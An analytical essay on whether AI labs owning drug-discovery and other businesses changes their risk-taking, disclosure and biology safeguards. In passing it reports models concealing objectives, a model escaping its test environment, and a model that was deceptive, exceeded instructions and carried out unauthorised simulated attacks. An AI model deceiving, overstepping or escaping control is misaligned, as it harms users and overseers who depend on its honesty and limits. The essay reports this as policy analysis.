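In April 2003, ten large investment banks agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle charges by US regulators. Investigators had found that some analysts privately mocked shares they were recommending. The Global Research Analyst Settlement barred the banks from paying analysts according to the banking business they helped to win and from bringing them to pitches for it. It also required the banks to give customers independent research for five years.

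*Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira, Wang and Zach, 2009) examined the effects of the settlement and related rules. Analysts whose banks had a relationship with a company were no longer more likely than other analysts to be optimistic about it, but they were still reluctant to be pessimistic. Recommendations overall became less informative, partly because many banks replaced five grades with three. *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias* (Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller, 2017) found that analysts' bias towards companies with ties to their bank fell substantially at banks that had signed the settlement but persisted at those that had not.

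This is moderately encouraging for AI labs, because rules about who pays evaluators can reduce bias, at least when a regulator enforces them against named companies. But labs might respond by making their reports vaguer. A system card that states only whether a model is above or below a threshold would be hard to call biased, but it would also be of little use to readers.

These comparisons have limits. Share prices revealed the analysts' errors within a year, and researchers had hundreds of recommendations to compare. If a lab underrates a hazard, no disaster may follow for a long time, and the absence of one proves little about the test's accuracy. Medicine has settled ways to measure whether a patient got better, but Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are none for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. She adds that it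 is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on the tests. Unlike in stock research, full publication can also be harmful, because a detailed account of how testers got a model to explain a pathogen would help people who want to make one.

The direction of a lab's bias is also less obvious. An underwriter wanted a high share price, and a drug maker wants a positive trial. A lab with a drug programme wants its model to be good at biology but would like it to score low for hazard, and the same test often measures both.

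### Habits from regulated businesses

Owning a regulated business could make a lab more open. Drug companies have long had to register trials, keep records that inspectors can examine and report results they would rather keep private. A lab that hires people from these companies might treat its model tests the same way. Compliance has been only decent. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre checked 4,209 trials whose results were due under US law in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), and found that 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all. Companies did better than universities and other non-industry sponsors, which suggests they have the staff and habits for it. However, they developed those habits under laws about trials, and nothing obliges them to apply the same care to a model.

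The transparency index offers a little more support. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses were much more open than the rest, and IBM scored 95. Corporate customers may insist on documents that consumers don't ask for. A lab's drug subsidiary could be such a customer, but it could also get the information privately from colleagues at the lab.

A stock market listing adds a stronger pressure. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, investors who lose money can sue a company over a false statement or important omission in its share offering filing, without having to prove that the company meant to mislead them. System cards don't carry this automatic liability.

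### Anthropic's prospectus as a test

Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026 shows that this liability produces statements no company would put in an advertisement. Its risk section takes up 69,800 of about 240,000 words. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also tells investors that misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions, could undermine its safety research when it uses them in-house. Its models have become better at concealing their objectives, and it says its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". It says the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

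Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, was less impressed. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and how much Anthropic would pay for safety. Both readings are reasonable. A company protects itself from lawsuits by listing everything that might go wrong, and it can do this in general terms without giving probabilities. Nobody vouches for the list, either. The cover of the prospectus carries the standard notice that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not passed judgment on the document's accuracy, and accountants audit the financial statements rather than the warnings.

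A prospectus also covers only part of the harm. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing presents harms as possible losses to Anthropic, not to the people who would suffer them. In the earlier example, a lab bore 10% of the harm from a disaster. Securities law requires the lab to tell investors about that 10% but gives it no reason to measure the rest. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, Delaware law also requires it to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects. Chakravorti finds that its disclosures so far describe effort rather than results, and proposes a separate statement of risks to the public.

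A stock market listing may even discourage openness elsewhere. Anthropic warns investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". A lawyer who has to defend every sentence of a risk report will want a shorter report. The risk of litigation also adds to the cost of publishing, and in Verrecchia's model a higher cost leads more companies to stay silent.

Shareholders may learn little about a downstream business in any case. US accounting rules generally require a company to report separate figures for a line of business only once it makes up at least 10% of the company's revenue, profit or assets. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in about 40 times what it had paid for Coefficient Bio. A lab of that size could run a drug programme for years before it had to show investors the programme's spending or earnings.

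## How much risk a lab with several businesses accepts

Outsiders see only what a lab decides, and a lab can make a dangerous decision without having much appetite for risk.

Suppose three labs each release a model with a 2% chance of causing a disaster. The first believes the chance is 0.1% because its tests missed the problem, so better tests would help. The second knows the true figure, but its risk appetite is high enough to accept it for the profits. The threat of a larger fine might change its mind. The third also knows the true figure, but it is a small lab with only $5 billion to lose in a disaster that would cost the public $200 billion. A larger fine would make no difference to this lab because it couldn't pay.

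Owning other businesses could affect how a lab perceives risk and how much it can pay, as well as how much risk it is willing to take. For example, the stock analysts who overrated their own banks' clients may have misjudged the shares rather than knowingly taken a risk.

### Why a lab might become bolder

A lab loses more by delaying a new model when one of its subsidiaries is waiting for it, as in the earlier worked example. Research on conglomerates and limited liability suggests other reasons a lab with several businesses might take more risk.

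Wilbur Lewellen argued in *A Pure Financial Rationale for the Conglomerate Merger* (1971) that businesses whose bad years fall at different times can borrow more safely together than apart. Suppose two businesses each owe lenders 40 a year, and each earns 100 in nine years out of ten and nothing in the tenth. As separate companies, each fails to pay one year in ten. If they merge, either business can cover the combined 80 alone, so the company fails to pay only when both have a bad year, which happens one year in a hundred if their bad years are independent.

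Rebecca Hann, Maria Ogneva and Oguzhan Ozbas found support for this in *Corporate Diversification and the Cost of Capital* (2013). Investors and lenders required a lower return from diversified companies than from comparable sets of single-business companies, especially when the divisions' incomes were less correlated. For the same cash flows, companies with the least correlated divisions were worth about 5% more than those with the most correlated ones.

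A lab with a second income could therefore survive a gamble that would bankrupt a lab without one. However, income from a business built on the lab's model protects it much less against a catastrophe than against an unpopular launch, because a disaster caused by the model could halt both model sales and the drug programme. In the example, the two bad years would then always coincide, and the group would fail to pay one year in ten, just as the separate businesses did.

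David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein explained in *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets* (2000) why a head office might support a weak division. Managers can spend their time lobbying the chief executive instead of running their divisions, and those whose divisions have the poorest prospects lose the least by doing this. The chief executive placates them with a bigger investment budget, which comes out of investors' money. In an AI lab, the chief executive could instead give them early use of a model or an exemption from a safeguard, and the managers of a struggling drug programme would have the most reason to ask. This is speculation, since the theory is about investment and there is no public evidence of labs granting such favours.

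Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) is about companies that can't pay for the harm they cause. Suppose a subsidiary with $400 million in assets has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in harm, and a $20 million precaution would remove the danger. The precaution would save the public $100 million on average. But it would save the parent only $4 million, because the subsidiary can't lose more than its assets, so the parent does better by skipping it. If the parent had to pay for all the harm, it would take the precaution.

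Putting a business in a separate subsidiary protects a lab less than it protects many parent companies. The subsidiary may shield the lab from claims over a drug trial, but people harmed by the model could sue the lab directly because the lab made it.

### Why a lab might become more careful

A lab that runs a drug programme in-house has no limited liability for it, so claims over a failed trial could reach everything the lab owns. In Shavell's example, an owner with assets of 10,000 and no limited liability would pay for the precaution.

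Businesses that share a name share a reputation. If a company's chatbot deceives its users, patients may trust the company's medicines less, even if a separate subsidiary makes them. Each business also brings its own regulators or government customers, who can act against a company they distrust. But governments don't always use this power to encourage caution. Nolan reports that the US Department of War labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in 2026 after the company refused to allow every lawful use of its models.

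Income from a second business can help a lab survive a gamble, but it can also remove the need to gamble by making the lab less dependent on its next launch. Suppose a lab with one product has a 30% chance of losing its investors and going bankrupt if it delays a model for eight weeks to finish testing. Releasing the model now carries a 2% risk of a disaster that would ruin the lab. If the lab cares mainly about survival, it releases the model. If a second business can pay the lab's bills, waiting no longer threatens its survival, so it can finish the tests.

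Managers do seem to value this security. In *Growing Out of Trouble*, Gormley and Matsa (2011) studied companies that faced possible lawsuits because their workers had handled chemicals newly identified as carcinogens. These companies tended to buy large, unrelated businesses, especially if their own finances were weak. This looks more like an attempt to avoid bankruptcy than an appetite for risk. It also makes labs harder to compare, since a lab might buy a safer business because it expects trouble from its models.

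### Evidence from polluting subsidiaries

In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2020) tested how companies behave when the law protects them from their subsidiaries' debts. The US Superfund law makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, at an average cost of $43 million each. Before 1998, some federal appeals courts held a parent company responsible for an insolvent subsidiary's site if the parent could have controlled the subsidiary. That year, the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Bestfoods* that a parent was liable as the site's operator only if it ran the polluting plant directly.

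The ruling made little difference in regions where courts already used a narrow rule, so Akey and Appel could compare plants there with plants in regions where parents had gained protection. They allowed for differences between parent companies and between chemicals. Their data covered 6,953 parents with an average of 2.8 subsidiary plants each.

Over the next five years, plants whose parent companies had gained protection released 5–9% more toxic waste into the ground than other plants. Akey and Appel found no sign these plants produced more, but they did 15–17% less to prevent pollution by changing their production processes. The share prices of the most exposed parent companies rose by about 1% around the court hearing, which suggests investors valued the protection.

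The increase came mainly from financially weak subsidiaries, and from parent companies that were close to financial distress or already had environmental liabilities. This supports both the argument that limited liability leads companies to take more risks and the one that financial security makes them more careful. A poorly funded subsidiary of a struggling lab would be the most worrying case. The percentages don't apply to AI, because a factory can save a little on pollution control every day, whereas a lab decides about catastrophic risk only a few times a year.

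Companies can also avoid liability by leaving dangerous work to others. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied hazards that cause disease many years after exposure. Large companies have a reason to hand such work to small firms, which may have closed by the time their former workers fall ill. They linked changes in US liability rules in the early 1970s to the rate at which small corporations entered risky industries, and estimated that attempts to avoid liability increased the number of small corporations in the United States by roughly 20% between 1967 and 1980. This estimate depends heavily on how well the comparison between industries accounts for the many other reasons small firms multiply.

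By this logic, a lab worried about lawsuits would avoid owning a drug company. It would sell its model to a small startup and let the startup run the trials. A lab that buys the business takes on more of the risk, and so has more reason to be careful. Forcing labs to sell such businesses could therefore make the work more dangerous if the buyers had little money to pay for any harm.

### Nuclear plants and the cost of a shutdown

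From the late 1990s, about half of US nuclear reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to independent companies that sold electricity on a competitive market. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compares how safety changed at these reactors and at those that stayed with utilities, and finds that safety improved after the sales. In a summary of the study, Hausman reports fewer malfunctions that caused unplanned power changes, fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and less radiation exposure for workers. The plants also generated considerably more electricity.

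If anything, these sales broke up vertically integrated companies, since utilities commonly delivered power to homes as well as generating it. The study is relevant here for Hausman's explanation that an accident stops a plant's income. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns $20 per megawatt-hour above its running costs. A 30-day shutdown would cost its owner $14.4 million before any repairs, while a utility whose regulated prices cover its costs would lose less.

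The finding is disputed. Zhen Lei and Chen-Hao Tsai reported a much smaller effect in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* after correcting several problems with the data and methods. When they left out 2008 and 2009, the effect on emergency shutdowns was no longer statistically significant. Hausman responded in a short *Comment* (2019). The safest conclusion is that the sales did not noticeably harm safety and may have improved it. This conclusion covers only fairly minor events, because there is no direct way to measure the risk of a catastrophe.

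Hausman also thinks the result depends on a strong regulator that can close unsafe plants. The equivalent for AI would be a regulator that could suspend a model after an accident. This would change how a downstream business affects the decision to wait. Suppose a group earns *c* a week from the model, testing takes *T* weeks, and a suspension would last *W* weeks. If testing cuts the chance of a suspension from *q*₀ to *q*₁, and the group has nothing else to lose, it waits if

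(*q*₀ − *q*₁) × *c* × *W* > *c* × *T*.

The weekly income *c* cancels out. In the earlier example, owning a software subsidiary raised the lab's loss for each week of delay from 100 to 150, but it would also raise the cost of a suspension by the same proportion. With eight weeks of testing and a year-long suspension, the group waits if testing cuts the chance of a suspension by more than about 15 percentage points, whether or not it owns the subsidiary.

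If the subsidiary can use the model in-house during the tests, it loses nothing by waiting but still loses 50 a week in a suspension. Waiting then costs the group 800 and a suspension costs it 7,800, so cutting the chance of a suspension by just over 10 percentage points is enough to make the group wait. Owning the subsidiary makes this group more careful about releasing the model, provided that a suspension would also stop in-house use.

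At present, an AI accident seldom stops a lab's income. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused its frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. OpenAI could still sell its existing models, and it launched a new one, GPT-6 Astra, the following month. Owning a drug company would not make an AI accident more likely to stop a lab's income. A drug regulator can stop a trial because a medicine looks dangerous, but it would have little reason to stop one because the lab's model had hacked a website.

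### How much labs have at stake

Anthropic paid roughly $400 million in stock for Coefficient Bio, according to The News International's *Anthropic sets up biology lab to expand AI drug research* (2026). Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $185 million a day, according to a securities filing that November. The purchase therefore cost little more than two days' revenue. The price doesn't include the running costs of Anthropic's biology lab, but even ten times as much would be only about three weeks' revenue.

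By a rough calculation, owning a drug business should have little effect on a release decision. If a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 5%, each week of delay would cost about $65 million in sales. If the drug business earned 10% a year on its purchase price, a completely wasted week would cost it less than $1 million, adding little more than 1% to the cost of delay. A drug programme could matter more if Anthropic's leaders expected it to become enormously valuable, but they would have to care about profits that are many years away.

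OpenAI has a larger commitment in the Deployment Company, where the guaranteed return to investors could cost about $700 million a year. That is still too little to dominate decisions at a company of OpenAI's size, and the engineers can continue some of their work with existing models.

The groups with a large business outside AI are mainly those that were successful before they had an AI lab. Google's parent, Alphabet, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, roughly three-quarters of it from advertising. High-Flyer was an established trading firm when it founded DeepSeek, and SpaceX had a substantial rocket and satellite business before it combined with xAI. These businesses can support a lab through a bad year, and a disaster could damage them too.

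We cannot judge from a business's size how much it depends on the lab's next model. Rockets can fly without xAI's chatbot, but Google has built Gemini into its search engine, so delaying a new Gemini model could also delay improvements to search. Isomorphic Labs depends more directly on AI, but it is a small part of Alphabet.

### OpenAI's shelved model

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Astra had done poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It was more deceptive than its predecessors and more likely to go beyond what it had been asked to do.

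Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra had a commercial cost. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that the decision came the day before OpenAI's annual developer event and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. But the loss was limited. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before. OpenAI therefore lost only the extra income a better model would have brought in. It also planned to reuse the underlying model in later versions, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

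OpenAI already controlled the Deployment Company, whose engineers could presumably have used a stronger model. If the cost of delay to such businesses determined whether a lab released a model, OpenAI would have been more likely to release this one. Its decision to hold the model back is therefore evidence against the view that downstream businesses make a lab reckless, though weak evidence because the Deployment Company was small compared with the rest of OpenAI.

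Ownership could even have favoured caution here, because an agent that lies or exceeds its instructions could do expensive damage to the Deployment Company's clients. But OpenAI would have had the same worry about ordinary business customers, and its public explanation did not mention the subsidiary.

OpenAI had other reasons to be careful that week. Beaumont (2026) notes in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Jackson adds that investors were reacting badly to news about unsafe models. On the day of the announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI may have been sincerely concerned about safety and also decided that releasing another troublesome model would be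 bad for business.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced a central promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary rules it uses to manage catastrophic risk. It had committed to pause a model's development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", but promises that it will stay in line with them if it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same.

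Anthropic (2026) explained the change by saying that tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that some of the strictest protections might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace of AI development.

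The argument that rivals would create the risk anyway changes how a lab decides which risks are acceptable. Suppose a new model carries a 1% risk of disaster, but rivals would create a 0.9% risk even if the lab held back. The lab would previously have asked whether 1% was acceptable, but now it could argue that releasing the model adds only 0.1 percentage points. That may be correct for one lab, but if every lab reasons this way, they all go ahead and nobody takes responsibility for the 0.9%. Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals addresses this problem only if the labs can check on each other.

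There is little evidence that downstream businesses caused the change. Anthropic announced it two months before buying Coefficient Bio and three months before its joint venture with investment firms. It could already have been planning these deals, but the sums were small and Anthropic did not cite the deals as a reason for the change. That omission is weak evidence, because a company would be unlikely to disclose such a motive.

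Anthropic's public explanations for easing its safety commitments focused on competitors. The company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement reported by Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. An executive said it made little sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

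OpenAI had adopted a similar exception in April 2025, before it took its stake in Thrive Holdings or set up the Deployment Company. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's safety framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A lab can evidently want this kind of freedom without owning a drug company or a consulting business.

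### Competition as the simpler explanation

Competition between labs could account for both decisions, because how much a lab loses by being cautious depends on what its rivals do. In February, Anthropic was considering a future in which it might have to stop while everyone else continued. In September, OpenAI faced a limited delay to one model, and Beaumont describes a broader push in the industry to slow down. Competition can also make a lab more careful to avoid bad products, since a customer whose AI agent lies can switch to another supplier.

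OpenAI still considers caution a competitive disadvantage. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, wrote in November that pausing the training and testing of its most capable models in September had come "at a real competitive cost". They called for shared rules so that careful labs would not fall behind. OpenAI has an interest in emphasising this disadvantage, because shared rules would also restrict its rivals, but the argument is consistent with the race models and with Anthropic's reasons for changing its policy.

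Competition is a convenient explanation, though, because it can fit both a stricter decision and a looser one. A better test would compare labs that face the same competitive pressure but have outside businesses of different sizes. But Jackson names Google, SpaceX's AI business and Meta as the trailing companies with huge incentives to ignore safety concerns and release their latest models. All three have large businesses outside their AI labs, so if they take more risks, it will be hard to tell whether they do so because of their other income or because they are behind.

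## Labs that develop medicines

Of the businesses AI labs own, drug development overlaps most with their safety work, because designing a medicine takes many of the same skills as designing a poison. *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022) describes an example from Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company. Their software normally penalised molecules it predicted would be toxic. They changed it to reward toxicity, and in less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules it rated as potentially lethal, including the nerve agent VX. They did not make any of the molecules, and the chemistry needed to produce a nerve agent is much harder than the design step.

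A lab with a drug programme has to decide how much to restrict public use of its model for biology, while its own scientists want as few limits as possible.

### How Anthropic moved from selling tools to owning drugs

Anthropic entered the field as a supplier, launching a set of tools for drug companies and researchers in October 2025. Its head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, talked about speeding up repetitive work but, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), said AI could not speed up clinical trials. But Anthropic never promised to leave the discoveries to its customers. *Claude for Life Sciences*, its launch announcement, states that the aim is to help researchers make discoveries and "eventually, to allow AI models to make these discoveries autonomously".

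Anthropic bought Coefficient Bio in April 2026 for $400 million in shares. The company was eight months old and had fewer than ten employees, so Anthropic paid more than $40 million per employee. The Decoder's *Anthropic drops 400 million in shares on an eight-month-old AI pharma startup* concludes that Anthropic mainly wanted the staff. They knew how to run a biotech company, including how to choose which diseases to pursue and which kinds of drug to try.

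In June Anthropic announced its own drug programmes for neglected diseases that the industry considers unprofitable. They would cover preclinical work, which is everything before tests in people. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs* reports that Anthropic is doing this because the work fits its mission and because first-hand experience would help it build better models and tools for the whole industry. Udinmwen (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%*, quotes Anthropic as later saying that "the best way to identify and work through these bottlenecks" was to get deeply involved in real drug programmes.

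In September Reuters reported that Anthropic had quietly built a wet lab, a place for physical experiments, in the San Francisco Bay Area. Kauderer-Abrams confirmed it, according to the story as carried by Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026). SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big* had already described the company's wet labs about a month after the Coefficient deal. A spokesperson said the Bay Area lab was "not for drug discovery specifically" and that Anthropic was not "competing with pharma and biotech companies" (Deutscher, *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab*, 2026).

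By then Anthropic had owned two drug programmes for about two months. It had bought Mithril Medicine in July but did not announce the purchase until 27 October. Mithril had one full-time employee, its founder Cody Tranbarger, who used Claude to coordinate 11 outside laboratories. It was working on two rare inherited diseases that weaken the muscles from childhood. In both, muscle cells lose their connection to the tissue around them, and Mithril's antibody is meant to bind to both the cells and the tissue, linking them again.

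*只有一个人的制药公司，被Anthropic在IPO前收购了* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese-language profile of the company, reports the first results in mice with one of the diseases. Mice on the highest dose had about twice the grip strength of untreated mice. Four of the eight untreated mice died, compared with one in the highest-dose group. If that group also had eight mice, a gap in deaths at least this favourable to the drug would occur by chance about one time in seven. The grip measurements are more encouraging, but the experiment was small and early.

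Human trials could begin at the end of 2028 at the earliest. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the Swiss drug maker Novartis, said at Anthropic's June event that a finished drug candidate takes about 12 years to reach approval and that about 8% succeed. At that rate, the chance that at least one of two candidates is approved would be about 15%, and Mithril's candidates are not finished yet.

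These long timelines are another reason that owning a drug programme should have little effect on when a lab releases a model. Eight more weeks of safety testing would equal about 1% of a 12-year programme. Ownership is more likely to affect which biological uses of the model the lab allows others and which it keeps for itself.

### AlphaFold before and after Isomorphic Labs

Google DeepMind has a longer record in this field than Anthropic. Its AlphaFold models predict the shapes of proteins, which helps chemists find where a drug could attach. DeepMind released one version before its sister company, Isomorphic Labs, had significant business, and another afterwards.

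DeepMind published AlphaFold 2 in *Nature* in July 2021, along with the code and the trained model, and soon put hundreds of thousands of predicted protein structures online for free. The trained model's licence at first excluded commercial use, but DeepMind dropped that condition in January 2022. Alphabet had announced Isomorphic two months earlier, so having a sister company that develops drugs did not stop DeepMind from helping that company's competitors.

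By 2024 Isomorphic had more to protect. That January it signed research deals with the drug makers Eli Lilly and Novartis, which paid $82.5 million up front and promised up to $2.9 billion more if the projects succeeded. In May Isomorphic and DeepMind published AlphaFold 3, which can also predict how a protein binds to other molecules, including the small molecules in most pills. The *Nature* paper described the method but did not include the code. Isomorphic could use the full model, while outsiders could use a free website for non-commercial work. The website allowed ten predictions a day and only a short list of small molecules, so a chemist could not test a new drug candidate on it.

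DeepMind was open about its commercial reasons. Pushmeet Kohli, who led its science research, told *Nature* that the company had to balance scientists' access against Isomorphic's ability to pursue drug discovery. DeepMind also cited biosecurity, which means preventing the misuse of biology, and said it had consulted more than 50 experts from biosecurity, research and industry.

Hundreds of scientists signed a letter of protest to *Nature*, arguing that nobody could properly check or build on the work without the code. One of the letter's authors, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper for the journal and asked for the code without success. Within days DeepMind doubled the daily limit and promised to release the code within six months. It released the code that November, but only academics could request the trained model, and they could not use it commercially.

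By then other groups had built their own versions from the published description. The startup Chai Discovery released Chai-1 in September 2024, and researchers at MIT released Boltz-1 in November under a licence that lets drug companies use it freely. Isomorphic's head start with this kind of model had lasted roughly half a year.

DeepMind's limits on AlphaFold 3 fit commercial aims better than biosecurity ones. After November 2024, a university chemist could get the model but a chemist at Pfizer could not, though the university chemist is not obviously less likely to misuse it. A biosecurity rule would have depended on who the applicants were and what they planned to make. The ban on new small molecules had some safety value, since poisons are often small molecules, but it also covered exactly what Isomorphic sells.

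Isomorphic has since become more secretive. In February 2026 it described a new system called the Drug Design Engine, which it said was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of predicting how unfamiliar molecules bind. It did not release the code or the trained model, and it revealed little about how the system works. Meanwhile, DeepMind let non-commercial researchers use AlphaGenome, which predicts the effects of changes in DNA and is further from Isomorphic's main business.

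AI companies in general became more secretive between 2021 and 2026, so Isomorphic may not explain the whole change. Isomorphic is still the best evidence that owning a drug business affects what a lab releases, because DeepMind gave the business as a reason for limiting the release. Ownership made this release narrower, which may have kept the model from a few people who would have misused it, but only until the open copies appeared.

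Anthropic has been more open so far. In August 2026 it reported a study in which Claude designed small proteins to attach to 15 targets, many of them common test cases in the field, and it published its instructions to Claude and all of its data. In September it released improved versions of more than 30 biology models made by other groups. These ran about four times as fast as the originals on average, according to Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026). Competing drug companies can use all of this. But Anthropic gave away little of commercial value, since small designed proteins are not a standard type of medicine. Mithril's antibodies will be a harder test of its openness.

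### What the biology safeguards block

Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), which reports the August study, states that protein design and other dual-use research were still among the subjects blocked in Claude Fable in August 2026. Dual-use research could help either a drug developer or someone making a weapon.

Safeguards like these inevitably block honest researchers too, because almost everyone who asks about viruses has a good reason. Suppose one biology request in 100,000 is malicious, and a filter blocks 95% of the malicious requests and 1% of the honest ones. Out of a million requests, it would block nine or ten malicious ones and about 10,000 honest ones. The lab might still consider that worthwhile if one of the malicious requests could lead to an epidemic.

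Long tasks make false alarms more disruptive. If Claude works through 200 steps to design a protein, and the filter has a 1% chance of wrongly interrupting each step, there is an 87% chance of at least one interruption. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% would lower that to 18%. These figures assume that the errors are independent, but in practice a filter that flags one step of a virology project will probably flag many others.

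Fable 5 passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so a researcher it turned away still had a good protein designer, though not the best one. In the August study, Mythos Preview, which was available only to a limited group, produced proteins that attached to their targets 26.7% of the time when it worked on all the targets at once. Opus 4.8, which anyone could use, managed 22.6%, compared with 10–15% in typical projects. Opus 4.8 also succeeded on one difficult target, a protein involved in inflammation, where Mythos Preview failed.

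That makes the safeguards look less like an attempt to cripple other drug companies. But if the weaker model can do much of the same work, it is also less clear how much the safeguards protect the public. Designing a protein that binds to a target is very different from making a virus spread, though, and the gap between the models may be larger for the more dangerous work.

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, launched on 17 September 2026, is meant to prevent these blocks for honest researchers. Anthropic reviews each applicant organisation's qualifications, security and ethics. Researchers at approved organisations can then use the strongest models with looser biology safeguards for work such as drug discovery. This arrangement is known as trusted access.

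Scientific credentials alone are a poor guide to who is safe. A week before the programme opened, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists in five cases for using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*). Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, notes that Anthropic acted voluntarily and that no legal guardrails would have stopped the work. The cases do not prove that anyone intended to make a weapon, but they are a good reason to review an applicant's project as well as their CV.

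### Who checks the lab's own scientists

Anthropic's biologists could do as much harm with an unrestricted model as biologists elsewhere. The FBI concluded that a researcher in the US Army's biodefence programme sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Anthropic has explained what outside organisations must show to get looser safeguards, but it is not publicly clear who carries out the equivalent checks on its own staff, or whether that person can refuse a project the company wants.

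American law leaves much of biosafety to the company. Anyone who wants to keep the most dangerous pathogens and toxins needs government approval. Institutions that take federal money for genetic engineering research need a biosafety committee with outside members to review the experiments. Companies without such funding generally follow the committee rules by choice. Neither system was designed to control who may use an AI model.

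Anthropic's own scientists have had access to Mythos 5 and at least one other model that outside biologists could not use. They used an unreleased research model to speed up the biology software that Anthropic gave away in September, although that task was closer to programming than to handling pathogens. Before releasing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had it design 12 proteins, and half of them attached to their targets.

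The August study looks like an exception, but it is weak evidence of restraint. Anthropic used Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, although Mythos 5 had been out since June, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reported that the company "kept the work off its most capable model". Outside laboratories need weeks to make and test proteins, so Anthropic may have designed these before Mythos 5 was ready. It described the study as the first of several experiments from which it had received laboratory data, and said it was already trying Mythos 5 on drug design.

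Anthropic asks other organisations to show that their scientists are trustworthy, but the public has to rely on Anthropic's word about its own scientists. None of this is evidence of carelessness. Anthropic can watch a small team closely, and most of the physical work on Mithril's drugs takes place at outside laboratories with their own safety procedures.

### Pressure to loosen the safeguards, and reasons to improve them

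A lab as large as Anthropic is unlikely to weaken its public biology safeguards just because they slow down its own drug scientists. Suppose it has 50 such scientists, who cost $400,000 a year each and lose a tenth of their time because the safeguards wrongly block their work. That wastes $2 million a year, which Anthropic took in about every 15 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The lab could also avoid the loss by exempting those 50 scientists from the safeguards.

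Paying customers put more pressure on a lab to loosen its safeguards than its own drug programmes do. Large drug companies spend between $150 billion and $200 billion a year on research, by Narasimhan's estimate, and a lab that blocks too much of their work will lose some of their business to a competitor. It would face this pressure even if it owned no drugs. Anthropic loosened its safeguards for vetted organisations about three months after Fable 5 came out, but it had promised them access from the start, so its own drug programmes may not have influenced the decision.

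A drug programme can also help a lab judge the biological risks of its models. Written tests measure whether a model knows how to do an experiment, but a lab with its own benches can check whether the model's instructions work by having someone follow them with harmless organisms. People who have run drug projects also know which steps are hard in practice, so they can tell requests whose answers would help someone make a weapon from those that only sound alarming. The lab could then block fewer requests overall while stopping more of the dangerous ones.

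But these experts have a stake in the answer. A biologist whose project needs the model may sincerely come to believe the risks are exaggerated, much as drug trials funded by a manufacturer tend to favour its product even when the methods look sound. Hiring biologists would improve safety most if some of them had no connection to the drug programme.

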